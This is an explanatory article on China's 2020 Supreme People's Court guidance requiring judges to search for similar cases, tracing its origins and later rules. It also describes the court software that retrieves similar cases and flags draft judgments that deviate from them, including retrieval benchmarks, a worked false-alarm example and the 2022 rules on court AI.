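# China's 2020 guidance on similar-case search and the court software that supports it

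## Why China's top court wanted judges to look at past cases

Chinese judges must look up earlier judgments before they decide certain kinds of case, a duty known as similar-case search (*lei'an jiansuo*). The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, set out this duty for the whole country in July 2020, in its Guiding Opinions on Unifying the Application of Law by Strengthening Similar Case Retrieval (the 2020 Guidance). A similar case is one that has a judgment already in force and resembles the pending case in its basic facts, disputed points or legal questions. The judge must record the search, and some of the results carry weight in the decision.

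Many courts also run software that finds similar cases for the judge, and some of it issues a warning when a draft judgment departs from them. The duty to search for similar cases is separate from this software, and a judge can meet it with a plain keyword search. Court leaders also supervised judges long before they had software to help them.

Chinese law is based on statutes, and until about 2010 the courts gave past judgments no official role. That changed because courts were deciding similar cases differently and because, from 2015, the Supreme People's Court (SPC) took away court leaders' power to approve most judgments before they were issued.

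### The courts and the people who run them

The *Organic Law of People's Courts of the People's Republic of China*, passed by China's legislature (National People's Congress, 2018), sets out four levels of courts: primary courts in counties and city districts, intermediate courts above them, a high court for each province or equivalent region, and the Supreme People's Court (SPC). There are also special courts, such as the maritime and financial courts. Most cases start in a primary court, and the judgment on a first appeal is final, so an ordinary dispute goes no further than an intermediate court. With more than 3,500 courts, the SPC cannot keep the law uniform through appeals alone.

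Under the Organic Law, higher courts "oversee" the adjudicative work of lower courts. They can reverse a judgment on appeal, but they do not command lower courts the way a ministry commands its branch offices. The SPC steers lower courts mostly by other means, which Yang (2021), an SPC vice-president, listed in *Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable*: hearing cases, writing judicial interpretations and other rules, issuing guiding cases, holding work meetings and training judges.

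The hierarchy is tighter inside a single court. One judge, or a panel of three or more, hears the case. Judges usually belong to divisions, each with a head, and the court president supervises the adjudicative work of the whole court. The adjudication committee, made up of the president, vice-presidents and senior judges, ranks above the panel. It decides legal questions in major, difficult or complicated cases, and the panel must carry out its decision. Courts may also hold meetings of specialist judges (often translated as "professional" or "presiding" judges' meetings), whose advice a panel can reject.

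### Past judgments before 2010

A Chinese judgment settles the dispute between the parties but does not make law for later cases. Hu and Yu (2008), in *案例指导制度若干重大疑难争议问题研究*, a study of disputed questions about case guidance, trace this to legal models borrowed from Germany and Japan in the last years of the empire and from the Soviet Union after 1949. Before this borrowing, Han officials had compiled decided cases for later use, and precedents were used alongside the code under the Ming and Qing dynasties.

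That history made modern reformers wary of precedent. The fullest recent account in English is Xu (2025), *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*, a study of more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021. Xu writes that many people saw precedent as a way for judges to override enacted law, and that jurists were already avoiding it in the early twentieth century. The People's Republic avoided it too.

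As early as 1953, according to Hu and Yu, the SPC drew general instructions from typical cases it had collected around the country, and from the 1980s it printed selected cases in its official gazette. But judges who consulted an earlier decision did not cite it in their judgments, and Xu points to court rules that expressly prohibited such references. The legislature also opposed a system of precedent, according to a Chinese scholar whose account appears in *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), a post on Susan Finder's blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor.

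Judges had a practical reason to look at past cases anyway. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *China's new judicial reforms on case law & other guidance* (2019) explains that Chinese statutes often leave important questions open and that the SPC has the hard job of filling in the detail. Until it does, a judge's closest guide is what another court did. Zhang, arguing in *论类似案件应当类似审判* that like cases should be treated alike, reports a survey by the Sichuan high court and Sichuan University in 2011 and 2012. In ten pilot courts, 93.7% of judges said they habitually checked for similar cases. The national figure was probably lower, because these courts were already trying out the use of cases and the judges were describing their own habits.

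In 2013, the SPC opened China Judgments Online, its public database of judgments. Gu (2018), in *判例自发性运用现象的生成与效应*, describes how "spontaneous" use of past judgments then spread quietly and widely, as people on all sides of a case brought up those that suited them without any rule requiring it. Gu attributes this partly to the database and partly to gaps in the written rules. So when the SPC turned to similar cases, it was regulating an existing habit.

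### Guiding cases and their slow uptake

The SPC first gave past cases an official role, though a narrow one, on 26 November 2010, when it created the guiding case, a judgment from any court in China that the SPC selects, edits, numbers and publishes. The SPC's Case Guidance Office prepares the candidates and its adjudication committee approves them. Under Article 7 of the 2010 provisions, other courts must *canzhao* these cases when they decide similar ones. English writers usually translate the verb as "refer to". Xu argues for "consult and follow", which is closer to the dictionary definition and considerably stronger.

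Under implementing rules of 13 May 2015, a court must follow the main points of a guiding case when the pending case resembles it in both basic facts and the application of law. If a party cites a guiding case, the court must respond in its judgment. The court quotes the guiding case as a reason for its decision but may not cite it as the legal basis, so the decision must still rest on a statute. The Library of Congress's *China* (2020), a note on the Guidance, takes this distinction from Article 10. Scholars disagree on whether guiding cases bind courts in practice.

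Uptake was slow. The figures that Xu collects from annual surveys show how slow:

| Period | Judgments citing a guiding case |
|---|---|
| 2012 to 2016, all five years together | 549 |
| Each year from 2017 | more than 1,000 |
| 2020, the peak year | 2,215 |

Chinese courts resolved 28.7 million cases in 2020, and about one in 13,000 cited a guiding case. By the end of 2022, 54% of courts had never cited one.

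Part of the explanation is that there were few guiding cases. The SPC published the first four in December 2011 and had reached only 143 by November 2020, by Yang's count, of which 93 were civil or enforcement cases. Most judges would rarely meet a dispute that one of them fitted. Chinese scholars also point to legal training that does not teach the use of cases, judges' unfamiliarity with reasoning by analogy, and the thin reasoning of many judgments. Citation counts understate the use of guiding cases, since researchers who compared their wording with that of judgments found that judges rely on them without citation many times more often than they cite them. Even so, a few new guiding cases a year could not make judgments consistent across 3,500 courts. Similar cases include ordinary judgments, so there were far more of them for judges to use.

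### A reform that left judges less supervised

The other pressure came from inside the courts, where a judge traditionally drafted a judgment and sent it up for approval. Parties therefore had to convince both the judge and a line of superiors who never appeared in court, according to China Justice Observer's *Why Is the Judicial Accountability System the Cornerstone of China's Judicial System* (2018). Reformers wanted the person who heard the case to decide it and answer for the decision.

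The Supreme People's Court (2015) wrote that principle into its opinions on judicial accountability of 21 September 2015. Under Article 6, the judges who hear a case sign the judgment, which can then be issued. Presidents, vice-presidents and division heads no longer review or sign judgments in cases they did not hear, except those the adjudication committee decides. Article 23 bars them from indicating how they think such cases should be decided, except in the committee and the judges' meetings. In return, judges carry lifelong responsibility for the quality of their cases. Under Article 28, however, judges whose decisions are later overturned are not at fault for an interpretation of the law that they can reasonably explain.

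The opinions first applied in pilot courts, and the reform went nationwide in 2016. *Judicial Reform of Chinese Courts (2013-2018)* (2019), the Supreme People's Court's own white paper, reports that single judges and panels came to decide more than 98% of cases directly. This figure measures who formally makes the decision and doesn't rule out informal influence beforehand, but the old routine of approval had plainly shrunk.

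The SPC feared that without supervision, the quality of judgments would fall and corruption might grow, according to China Justice Observer. Similar cases were already part of its response in 2015. Article 24 of the opinions lists four kinds of case in which court leaders may still demand a report on progress and on the panel's conclusions. One is a case whose outcome may conflict with judgments in similar cases of the same court or a higher one. The other three are group disputes that may affect social stability, difficult cases with wide social impact, and cases with complaints of illegal conduct by the judge. A leader who disagrees with the panel cannot change its decision, but can send the case to the judges' meeting or the adjudication committee, and the system must keep a record of the intervention.

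This gave consistency a second use. A court president who no longer reads every draft needs some way to tell which ones to worry about, and a departure from earlier judgments is fairly easy to spot.

### From a phrase in 2015 to a national duty

The 2015 opinions contain very little about searching for similar cases. Article 8 mentions "reference to similar cases" as one way to unify standards, but doesn't specify when judges should search or what they should record. The SPC tightened the guidance over the next five years.

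In April 2017, the Supreme People's Court (SPC) told judges to search for similar and related cases before giving judgment. Du (2019), in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases*, connects this step with the supervision of trials and the SPC's confidence in big data and artificial intelligence. In January 2018, the SPC launched its own case-push system, software that selects similar cases for a pending one. Under the rules of this period, a judge whose search showed that the intended decision matched earlier ones could go ahead, but a judge who meant to change the court's standard had to take the case to the adjudication committee.

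Courts in Hunan province were already asking for a written search report when the law was in dispute or similar cases might end differently. On 4 December 2018 the Supreme People's Court (2018) extended much the same requirement to courts in general. The responsible judge had to prepare a report and explain it to the panel or the judges' meeting. Court leaders could demand the report in any of the four kinds of case they were entitled to supervise. In the same document, the SPC called for automatic monitoring of results that deviate from the norm.

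The compulsory search report was a few months old when the SPC issued its five-year reform outline on 27 February 2019. In point 26, the court called for better "mandatory searches and reporting" for similar cases and new types of case, which made the practice a reform task for 2019 to 2023. Detailed rules were still missing, and Supreme People's Court Monitor noted in June 2019 that it was not entirely clear what judges were supposed to search.

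Some high courts issued their own rules on similar-case search before the SPC did. Wang and Sun (2020) compare two sets of these rules in *对最高人民法院《关于统一法律适用加强类案检索的指导意见（试行）》的解读*, a law-firm commentary on the Guidance. The Beijing high court's rules, dated 2 December 2019, were more detailed and required a search in all ordinary civil cases. Jiangsu's, dated 14 July 2020, were more general and closer to what the SPC adopted. The SPC issued the Guidance on 27 July 2020, and it took effect on 31 July. The SPC did not adopt Beijing's requirement to search in all ordinary civil cases. Wang and Sun read this as leaving individual courts more discretion over how far to search, and it also spares judges the work in routine cases.

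The SPC stated both of its aims, consistent decisions and deeper accountability reform, in an English notice carried in China Daily's *SPC issues guidance on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions* (2020). Yang told the Singapore judges that the SPC "links the mandatory search for similar cases with the judicial accountability system".

Outside observers weigh these two reasons differently. Supreme People's Court Monitor describes the Guidance mainly as a technical reform that could make litigation more predictable. Fan (2025), in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, a study of how courts manage their judges, sees a longer pattern in which courts delegate power to judges and then build new controls in response. Since 2023, courts have again promoted internal review by their leaders and numerical indicators of quality. The sequence from 2015 to 2020 fits Fan's pattern well, but gaps in Chinese legislation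 would have given the SPC enough reason to want consistency even if it had never changed how judgments were approved.

### What a "guiding opinion" is

The 2020 Guidance is neither a statute nor a judicial interpretation. The Organic Law lets the SPC issue judicial interpretations on legal questions that arise in court work, and a full meeting of the court's adjudication committee must approve each one. An interpretation explains in more detail what a statute means, and courts apply it to the parties before them.

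A guiding opinion is a policy document addressed to the courts. This one sets out how judges should work and does not change the parties' statutory rights. CMS's *PRC Supreme Court issues Guiding Opinion on using 'Precedents'* (2020), a law firm's note, describes such opinions as normally binding on courts in practice "although such opinions are not law in a technical sense". The SPC also marked the Guidance as a trial version, which allows it to revise the rules later.

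The difference may not feel large to a judge. The SPC oversees every other court, the president of the judge's court can ask to see the search report in cases open to supervision, and courts keep performance files that count towards promotion.

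## When judges must search and what they must do with the results

The 2020 Guidance has 14 short articles, which mostly follow the order of a judge's work. Xu and Ye (2020), lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, read them as covering civil, criminal and administrative proceedings.

### What counts as similar, and when the duty applies

Article 1 defines a similar case as one that resembles the pending case and whose judgment is in force, so a decision still open to appeal does not count. Earlier SPC documents, from 2017 and 2018, left judges to work out what "similar" meant, and they came to different answers, according to *Ordering the Courts*, a commentary in the Shanghai-based online magazine Sixth Tone.

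The definition leaves unclear how similar two cases must be. The Chinese text, which Supreme People's Court Monitor quotes, lists the three features to compare (basic facts, disputed points and legal questions) with no "and" or "or" between them. The Library of Congress translation uses "or", while Li and Yu (2020), in *New Guiding Opinion from the Supreme People's Court of the PRC*, use "and". A judge who requires all three features to match will find far fewer similar cases than one who requires only a shared legal question.

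Article 2 sets out when a judge must search:

1. The judge or panel plans to take the case to the specialist judges' meeting or the adjudication committee.
2. There is no clear rule for deciding the case, or the courts have not yet settled on one.
3. The court president or a division head asks for a search under their supervisory powers.
4. The case needs a search for some other reason.

China Justice Observer's *When Should Chinese Judges Retrieve Similar Cases?* (2020) explains that the SPC did not require a search in every case because judges lack the time. A court can easily check whether the first or third situation has arisen, since people other than the judge are involved. The second depends largely on the judge, because one who thinks the law is clear has no reason to search and may never learn that other courts see the point differently. The fourth is open-ended, and no other article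 of the guidance narrows it.

### Where and how judges search

The duty to search falls on the judge in charge of the case, even when a panel decides it. Article 3 makes that judge responsible for the truthfulness and accuracy of the search, and lists China Judgments Online and databases of trial cases as places to look. Under Article 5, the judge can search by keyword, look up cases connected with a statutory provision, or start from one case to find related ones.

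Article 4 arranges the sources in four tiers.

| Tier | What the judge searches | Effect of a similar case (Article 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guiding cases | The judge must follow it, with narrow exceptions |
| 2 | Typical cases published by the SPC, and the SPC's own judgments | The judge may consider it |
| 3 | Cases that the province's high court has published for reference, and that court's judgments | The judge may consider it |
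| 4 | Judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court | The judge may consider it |

The provincial cases in the third tier are separate from the reference cases that the SPC has approved for its own database since 2024.

CMS finds the wording on priority "not entirely clear" but concludes that each tier outranks the ones below it. The judge works down the list and may stop on finding a similar case. The Chinese sentence, which Wang and Sun quote, uses *keyi*, "may", so the judge can also go on, although some English versions make it sound as if the search ends there. A primary court judge has good reason to go on, because appeals normally go to the intermediate court above, whose judgments are in the last tier. A judge who stops at the third tier could miss a ruling by that court.

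The list does not include other provinces, so a judge in Sichuan does not have to look at what the Guangdong high court has decided. Courts in two provinces can therefore both follow the Guidance and still disagree on a question the SPC has not dealt with.

Some judges can also consult specialised collections. Supreme People's Court Monitor cites Yu Tongzhi, a senior judge and an editor of *Reference to Criminal Trial*, a journal of the SPC's five criminal divisions. On the day the Guidance took effect, Yu published an article advising criminal judges to search the journal's cases first. The Guidance does not give the journal its own tier.

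Outside the first tier, judges give priority to cases from the past three years. China Justice Observer attributes this to the need for timely answers to new questions. In *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts*, an exchange with Yuan Ye, the law professor Donald Clarke contrasts this preference with a system of precedent, where a court's earlier decision is itself a reason to decide the same way again. The preference suggests to him that the SPC cares more about courts agreeing with one another at any given moment, like "a bureaucratic machine striving for error reduction". Yuan agrees that internal consistency is arguably the SPC's main motive. Guiding cases fit this reading less well, since judges must follow them however old they are, but there are few of them.

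### The comparison and the search report

The judge then compares the search results with the pending case and decides which are similar. Article 6 leaves this decision to the judge in charge, as Xu and Ye point out. A judge who finds that a case is not similar has no duty to follow it.

Articles 7 and 8 make the judge show the work. In any case where the search is compulsory, the judge can explain the results during the panel's deliberations, at the judges' meeting and in the trial report, the internal account of the case that the judge writes for the court. The alternative is a separate search report. The written record goes into the case file. According to Wang and Sun (2020), in *Commentary on Supreme Court's Guiding Opinions on Similar Cases*, the English version of their note, it must cover:

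- who searched, and when
- the platform and the method
- the results, with the main points of the similar judgments
- the disputed points of the pending case

The judge must also record how the search was used. With these details, a colleague or a court president could repeat the search and check whether the judge had missed anything. Supreme People's Court Monitor notes that trial reports are confidential and that the parties and their lawyers cannot see them. A losing party therefore cannot learn from the report whether the judge overlooked a helpful case or found it and rejected it.

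### What weight the results carry

If the search finds a similar guiding case, Article 9 requires the judge to *canzhao* it, the same verb as in the 2010 provisions, unless the case conflicts with a newer law, administrative regulation or judicial interpretation, or a newer guiding case has replaced it. The judge may take any other similar case into consideration (*cankao*). CMS translates both verbs as "referring" and marks the difference with "shall" and "may". The SPC's own English notice, carried by China Daily, uses the firmer "comply with" for guiding cases.

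*"应当参照":适度变通的类案同判义务* (2024), a Chinese study of the phrase "should refer to", argues that the duty to refer to an earlier case arises only once the judge has found it similar to the current one, and that the judge can then moderately adjust the outcome to allow for the remaining differences.

Two SPC judges, Liu Shude and Hu Jixian, grade the sources more finely in an article that China Justice Observer summarises. In their view, guiding cases have "obvious" binding force. Cases from the SPC and the province's high court have strong implicit force, because higher courts can review and overturn lower courts' judgments. Judgments of the judge's own court and the next court up have weak implicit force. That last grade seems too low for a primary-court judge, because the next court up hears appeals against that judge's decisions. China Justice Observer also expects such judgments to be highly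 persuasive in practice.

The Guidance does not specify what judges must do when they want to depart from a similar case that is not a guiding case. The older rules cover this situation by sending such departures to the adjudication committee, and Yang described them as still in use in November 2020. A new type of case that would create a new standard goes first to the judges' meeting, and the court president or division head then decides whether to recommend it to the committee. An ordinary past judgment therefore does not bind the judge, but departing from it takes more work and involves senior colleagues.

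### Answering the parties

Prosecutors, parties and lawyers can also submit cases. Article 10 repeats the 2015 rule that if one of them relies on a guiding case, the court must state in the reasoning of its judgment whether it followed that case and why. If they rely on any other kind of case, the court can respond through *shiming*, a judge's power to clarify matters for the parties, or by other means, before, during or after the hearing.

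Supreme People's Court Monitor suspected that judges would mostly answer orally to reduce their own risk under the accountability system. An oral answer also leaves the parties with less to use on appeal. The parties cannot read the trial report, so the court's answer is their main way of checking how it treated earlier cases.

Article 10 appears to cover civil as well as criminal cases, although Wang and Sun describe it as a rule for criminal cases. It mentions prosecutors and defenders, but also parties and their litigation agents, who appear in civil suits, and both the Library of Congress and Xu and Ye apply it to litigants generally. CMS notes that private lawyers are at a disadvantage in preparing their arguments if courts and prosecutors have complete case databases and the lawyers do not.

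### When similar cases conflict

If a search shows that courts have decided the same question differently, Article 11 allows the judge to weigh factors such as the level of each court, the date of each judgment and whether an adjudication committee discussed it. These factors concern a judgment's origin. The article does not list the quality of the reasoning, but it allows judges to consider other factors.

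The judge can also use a procedure that the SPC set up in October 2019 to resolve differences in how courts apply the law. Xu and Ye describe this as reporting the question to a designated SPC division for direction. A conflict found in one case can therefore lead to an answer for courts elsewhere.

### What the Guidance asks of courts, and the place of software

The last three articles cover general arrangements rather than individual cases. Under Article 12, courts are to improve the technology for similar-case search, train people to use it and build case databases. Under Article 13, they are to regularly summarise the results of their searches, share the summaries within the court system and file them with the next court up. Article 14 sets the date the guidance takes effect.

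None of the Guidance's 14 articles requires a judge to use AI. Article 12 comes closest to addressing AI, but it gives the task of developing technology to courts as institutions. Yang also treated the duty and the software separately, describing first the compulsory search and then a system that could "to some extent" suggest possible similar cases.

### An invented example

Suppose a man buys an online game account through a trading website. The original owner takes the account back, and the buyer sues the website in a county court to recover the price. No statute or judicial interpretation clearly covers the website's liability, so the judge must search for similar cases.

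The judge finds no similar guiding case, and nothing similar among the SPC's typical cases and judgments. In the third tier, a keyword search brings up an 18-month-old judgment from the province's high court. The high court held another website liable because the site had promised buyers that it checked sellers' identities. The defendant in the new case made the same promise. The judge decides that the cases are similar and stops searching, as Article 4 allows. The search report gives the date, the database, the keywords, the high court's main point, the question in dispute and the judge's plan to follow the high court. The judge explains the result to the panel and puts the report in the file.

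The website's lawyer then cites a guiding case, also invented, in which a trading platform was not liable for a seller's fraud. The judge had seen this case and thought it too different, but now the court has to address it in the judgment. If the panel decides the guiding case is similar, it outranks the high court's judgment and the buyer will probably lose. But if the platform in the guiding case never promised to check identities, the court can point to this difference and still find for the buyer. A spoken answer at the hearing would have been enough if the lawyer had instead cited a judgment from a neighbouring province.

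### How the duty grew after 2020

The SPC first extended the search duty for its own judges. Its Implementing Measures for the Unified Application of Law, which took effect on 1 December 2021, list nine situations that require a search, according to CMS's *PRC Supreme People's Court Enacts New Document to Unify Standards* (2021). CMS presents the list as applying to judges generally, but China Justice Observer's *SPC Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System* explains that the additions apply when the SPC itself hears cases. This fits the Measures' references to the SPC's own panels and committee.

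Four of the additions closely match the four kinds of case in which the 2015 accountability opinions let court leaders demand a report. SPC judges must now search in these cases whether or not a leader asks them to. A search is also compulsory when the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecuting body, formally challenges a judgment. Litigants can trigger a compulsory search themselves by citing a guiding case or an SPC judgment.

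Judges at the Supreme People's Court can limit their search to guiding cases and the court's own judgments. If the planned outcome conflicts with either, or would set a new standard, the case must go to the judges' meeting or the adjudication committee, a step the Guidance does not include.

The next change, which reached every court, came on 27 February 2024, when the SPC opened the People's Court Case Database, a collection of guiding cases and reference cases. Mondaq's *The People's Court Case Database Is Open to the Public* reports 3,711 cases at launch, including 1,643 civil and 1,453 criminal cases. Finder's *Update on the People's Court Case Database* reports 4,338 ten months later. The entries are edited summaries, not original judgments. Lower courts, universities and members of the public can propose cases, and the SPC's specialist divisions and its Research Office review each one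 before it is added.

The SPC issued rules for the database on 7 May 2024, effective the next day. According to Mok (2024), in *Supreme People's Court, Work Rules for the Development and Operation*, they open the collection to the public as well as to courts. This partly meets CMS's earlier complaint about access. Excerpts translated by the law firm SLW in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* show that the rules go beyond the Guidance. Article 19 requires courts at all levels to search the database when they hear a case and to refer to similar cases in it when they decide. Article 21 lets judges use a reference case in their reasoning but not as the legal basis of the judgment. If a litigant cites any case from the database, the court must respond in the written judgment, which the SPC required only for guiding cases in 2020.

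It is not quite clear how often judges must search the database. Finder describes the search as part of a similar-case search, which would limit it to cases where a similar-case search is already required. But Article 19 contains no such limit. *人民法院案例库若干重要问题解读* (Zhou et al., 2024), a commentary by the SPC Research Office's case team, also states the duty for cases in general. On that reading, the SPC now requires a search in every case, which it declined to do in 2020, but the collection to be searched is far smaller. Article 4 of the database rules keeps it small by generally allowing no more than two reference cases on the same legal question. Courts also consider judges' use of the database when they evaluate performance.

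The SPC does not appear to have revised or replaced the 2020 Guidance, which remains a trial document. At the end of 2024, Finder still described an updated version as a possibility, and expected one to incorporate the new database. The four tiers in the 2020 Guidance do not include reference cases, which the database rules rank above every other kind except guiding cases. In September 2026, Cao (2026), in *The Evolution, Structure, and Challenges of China's Case Guidance System*, still described widespread confusion among judges about which cases outrank which, and called for common rules on search and citation built around the database.

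## How software finds similar cases and flags unusual judgments

A case-push system uses the case file to list similar cases, so the judge doesn't have to enter keywords. The Supreme People's Court started its own system on 5 January 2018, according to its *China further promotes smart court construction* (2018). Some local courts had such systems earlier. Shanghai's C2J system was sending judges relevant statutes and similar cases in 2012, according to *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on court technology.

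China has many such systems because budget rules make the SPC and local courts pay for their systems separately, according to *我国智慧法院体系工程的模式框架和创新实践* (Xu Jianfeng, Sun and colleagues, 2022), an account of court technology by the head of the SPC's information centre and his co-authors. Local courts therefore built their own, and the SPC tries to connect them and spread the ones that work well.

### From the case file to a list of cases

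The details vary, but a case-push system generally works in four steps:

1. Court staff scan the paper documents, or the parties submit electronic ones, and software sorts them into a digital file.
2. The software extracts the facts and legal elements that matter, such as the charge, the value of stolen goods or the clause in dispute, and labels them.
3. It compares the result with past judgments, gives each one a score and ranks them.
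4. The highest-ranked cases appear in the system where the judge handles the case, often beside suggested statutes.

The second step is hard because a case file may describe a legal element without using its legal name. *JUREX-4E* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Chinese law, under which robbery requires violence, coercion or similar means. A man lured his victim into a room, locked the door and took 170,000 yuan. The court held that locking the victim in was enough to suppress resistance and so counted as violence. Software that looks for blows or weapons would miss this detail, which is what makes the case useful to another judge.

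### Matching words and matching meaning

Software scores past judgments for similarity in two main ways. Keyword scoring adds up the words that two texts share, giving rare words more weight. Neural text matching uses a trained model to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is how close the two vectors are.

Suppose the pending case reads: "The defendant took a phone from the victim's coat on the metro." The database holds two earlier cases, all three being invented:

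- Case A: "The accused lifted a handset from a passenger's jacket on an underground train."
- Case B: "The defendant showed a knife and took the victim's phone on the metro."

Keyword scoring puts Case B first because it shares most of its important words with the pending case, while Case A shares almost none. But Case A is a theft, like the pending case, and Case B is a robbery. Neural matching should link "handset" with "phone" and move Case A up the list. It may still rank Case B just as high, because both cases are about someone losing a phone on a train, and the knife that makes Case B a robbery is only a small part of the text.

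One remedy is to compare the legal elements of cases. Chinese criminal lawyers commonly divide a crime into four elements: who committed it, what interest the law protects, the offender's state of mind, and the conduct with its results. Liu and colleagues had legal experts describe these elements for 155 charges, which took seven months. A language model then used the descriptions to rewrite each case under the four headings, and the system matched the rewritten cases by comparing their vectors.

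### Measuring accuracy

To test a retrieval method, researchers need cases that lawyers have already rated for similarity. *LeCaRDv2* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a large Chinese test set of this kind, built from 4.3 million criminal judgments on China Judgments Online. The set has 800 queries and 55,192 candidate cases. Each query is the facts section of a judgment, and the method must find similar judgments among the candidates.

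To include both easy and hard queries, the researchers took 600 from the 50 most frequent charges, 12 for each. They chose these partly by whether a model predicted the charge correctly and how confident it was. Another 100 queries come from appeals and retrials, where lawyers are more likely to disagree, and the rest involve disputes over procedure.

Nobody could read millions of judgments for each query, so software first picked out likely candidates by keywords, neural matching and the statutes applied. Any similar case that all three methods missed never reached the specialists in criminal law, who then judged the candidates' relevance. They used three aspects that the researchers drew from SPC documents: the penalty, the procedure and how the law characterises the conduct. In an earlier version of the test set, relevance had depended only on the facts.

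A common measure for ranked lists is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives higher scores to methods that put the most relevant cases at the top. Each result has a relevance grade, say from 0 to 3, which the formula divides by log₂(position + 1). A case in first place keeps its full grade, one in second place keeps 63% of it and one in third place keeps half. The formula adds up these discounted grades and divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order.

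Three cases with grades 3, 2 and 0 score 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26 when listed in that order, which is the maximum and gives an NDCG of 1. In reverse order they score 0 + 1.26 + 1.5 = 2.76, so the NDCG is 2.76 / 4.26, or about 0.65.

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested several leading methods and found "significant room for improvement". Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that retrieval improved when the language model had the experts' descriptions of the legal elements. Other lawyers rated the experts' descriptions 4.60 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.96 for the model's own. Language models have improved a good deal since then, so the gap may now be smaller.

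Such tests do not measure the performance of the courts' own systems. LeCaRDv2 covers only criminal cases, and its queries are orderly statements of fact that a court wrote after the trial, whereas a case-push system must work from the parties' conflicting documents. LeCaRDv2's three aspects of relevance also leave out the rank of the court, so a method could score well even if it ranked a county court's judgment from a distant province above a guiding case, which judges should consult first under the 2020 Guidance.

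Most published figures for the courts' systems do not measure how well they find similar cases. Xu Jianfeng and colleagues report that clerical work at judges' desks fell by more than 30%, and they track speech recognition accuracy across regional accents, but the results they discuss do not include how often the recommended cases were similar. In *Automating Fairness?*, a study of how Chinese courts took up AI, Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) conclude that the data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested.

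Judges who work with the software also see problems. *从经验理性到数字理性* (Xiao, Ji and Niu, 2024), written at a district court in Shanghai, finds difficulties at every stage, from the underlying data to how judges cite the results. It proposes building the systems around the People's Court Case Database, which would give the software cleaner material but far fewer cases.

### How a deviation alert works

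A deviation alert checks the judge's draft judgment against the outcomes of similar cases. Stern and colleagues describe this kind of automated pattern analysis as a way to monitor judges as well as standardise their decisions.

Before such a system can run, someone must decide which past cases count as similar. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) notes that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what is "similar". The designers must also decide what outcome to expect based on those cases, such as their median sentence, and how far a judgment can differ from it before the system issues a warning. A narrow limit produces many alerts, most of them about harmless differences, while a wide one lets unusual judgments through.

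The last choice is who sees the warning and what happens next. The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning" that some courts were then trying out. CGTN (2022), a state broadcaster, describes a version in which the judge must further explain the inconsistency. The University of Cologne account describes a stricter process, in which judges must justify the difference to court leaders before they can proceed, and some platforms propose a correction. The software does not change the judgment in either account, but the stricter process gives judges an obvious reason to stay close to the average.

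The intermediate court in Yibin, a city in Sichuan, uses a platform that warns higher-ranked courts about certain cases. Each court sets in advance which kinds of case the platform should flag, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*. A person at the higher court looks at each flagged case and decides whether it needs more supervision. If it does, the higher court guides the lower one through the same platform.

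Yibin's platform therefore flags cases by type, and does not necessarily calculate how far a draft judgment is from the norm. It also raises a problem for appeals, because if the intermediate court has already guided a county court towards a result, the losing party appeals to the court that gave the guidance.

### A false alarm

In this example with invented figures, a judge drafts a sentence of eight months for a defendant who stole goods worth 30,000 yuan. The software compares the draft sentence with those given for past thefts of a similar value and warns if it is more than 30% above or below the median.

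| Comparison group | Past sentences (months) | Median | Range without an alert | Draft of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts of similar value | 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 14, 15, 16 | 13 | 9.1 to 16.9 | Alert |
| Thefts of similar value in which the defendant confessed and repaid the victim | 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 5.6 to 10.4 | No alert |

Unlike any defendant in the first group, this one had confessed and repaid the victim. The draft sentence is in line with those in the cases that resemble this one. The software flagged it because it was compared with the wrong group, and the judge now has to explain a sentence that isn't unusual.

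Adding more circumstances to the comparison does not fully solve this, because each one makes the group smaller, and in a group of five a single unusual sentence can move the expected range. A good match also does not prove that the past sentences were right. If courts have been too harsh with a certain kind of defendant, the first judge to correct this will set off the alert.

Missing judgments can distort the comparison group as well. Courts posted 19.2 million judgments on China Judgments Online in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The number rose to nearly 11 million in 2025. Since January 2024, the courts have had an internal national database of judgments. Software that uses this database may have better data, but outsiders cannot search the database to check whether a comparison was fair.

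### The 2022 rules on court AI

On 8 December 2022 the Supreme People's Court (2022) issued opinions on regulating and strengthening the use of AI in the courts. Under Article 5, AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances. Its results can serve only as a reference for deciding cases or for supervising and managing trials. Judges remain responsible for their decisions. Users may choose whether to accept AI's help and may stop using it at any time.

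The opinions support both kinds of tool. Case-push systems come under Article 8, on help with handling cases, while deviation alerts come under Article 10, on court management, next to tools for detecting irregular conduct and preventing corruption. The right to refuse works well for case-push systems, since a judge can ignore a list of cases. It is less clear how the right applies to alerts, because the "user" may be the court president who receives the alert, and the opinions do not explain whether a judge can keep a draft out of the comparison.

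Article 6 requires courts to make the workings of AI systems open to explanation, testing and review by the bodies responsible for them. When a product goes into use, its functions, performance and limits must be described in terms users can easily understand. A supplier would therefore have to tell judges how well a case-push system performs, although the opinions set no minimum accuracy and do not require publication.

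### Did judges have to obey the AI?

Many press reports in 2022 claimed that Chinese judges must consult AI in every case and explain any refusal to follow it. The stories go back to the article by Xu Jianfeng and colleagues. In the South China Morning Post article *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen reported that AI had a role in every verdict and that the system reached the desk of every working judge.

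The article does describe a network that reaches every judge's desk. But it lists recommending similar cases as one of several aids, along with help with drafting and error correction, and mentions no duty to consult AI or to explain a refusal. The press coverage also exaggerated another finding. Chen wrote that AI had cut a judge's average workload by over a third, but the article refers only to clerical work.

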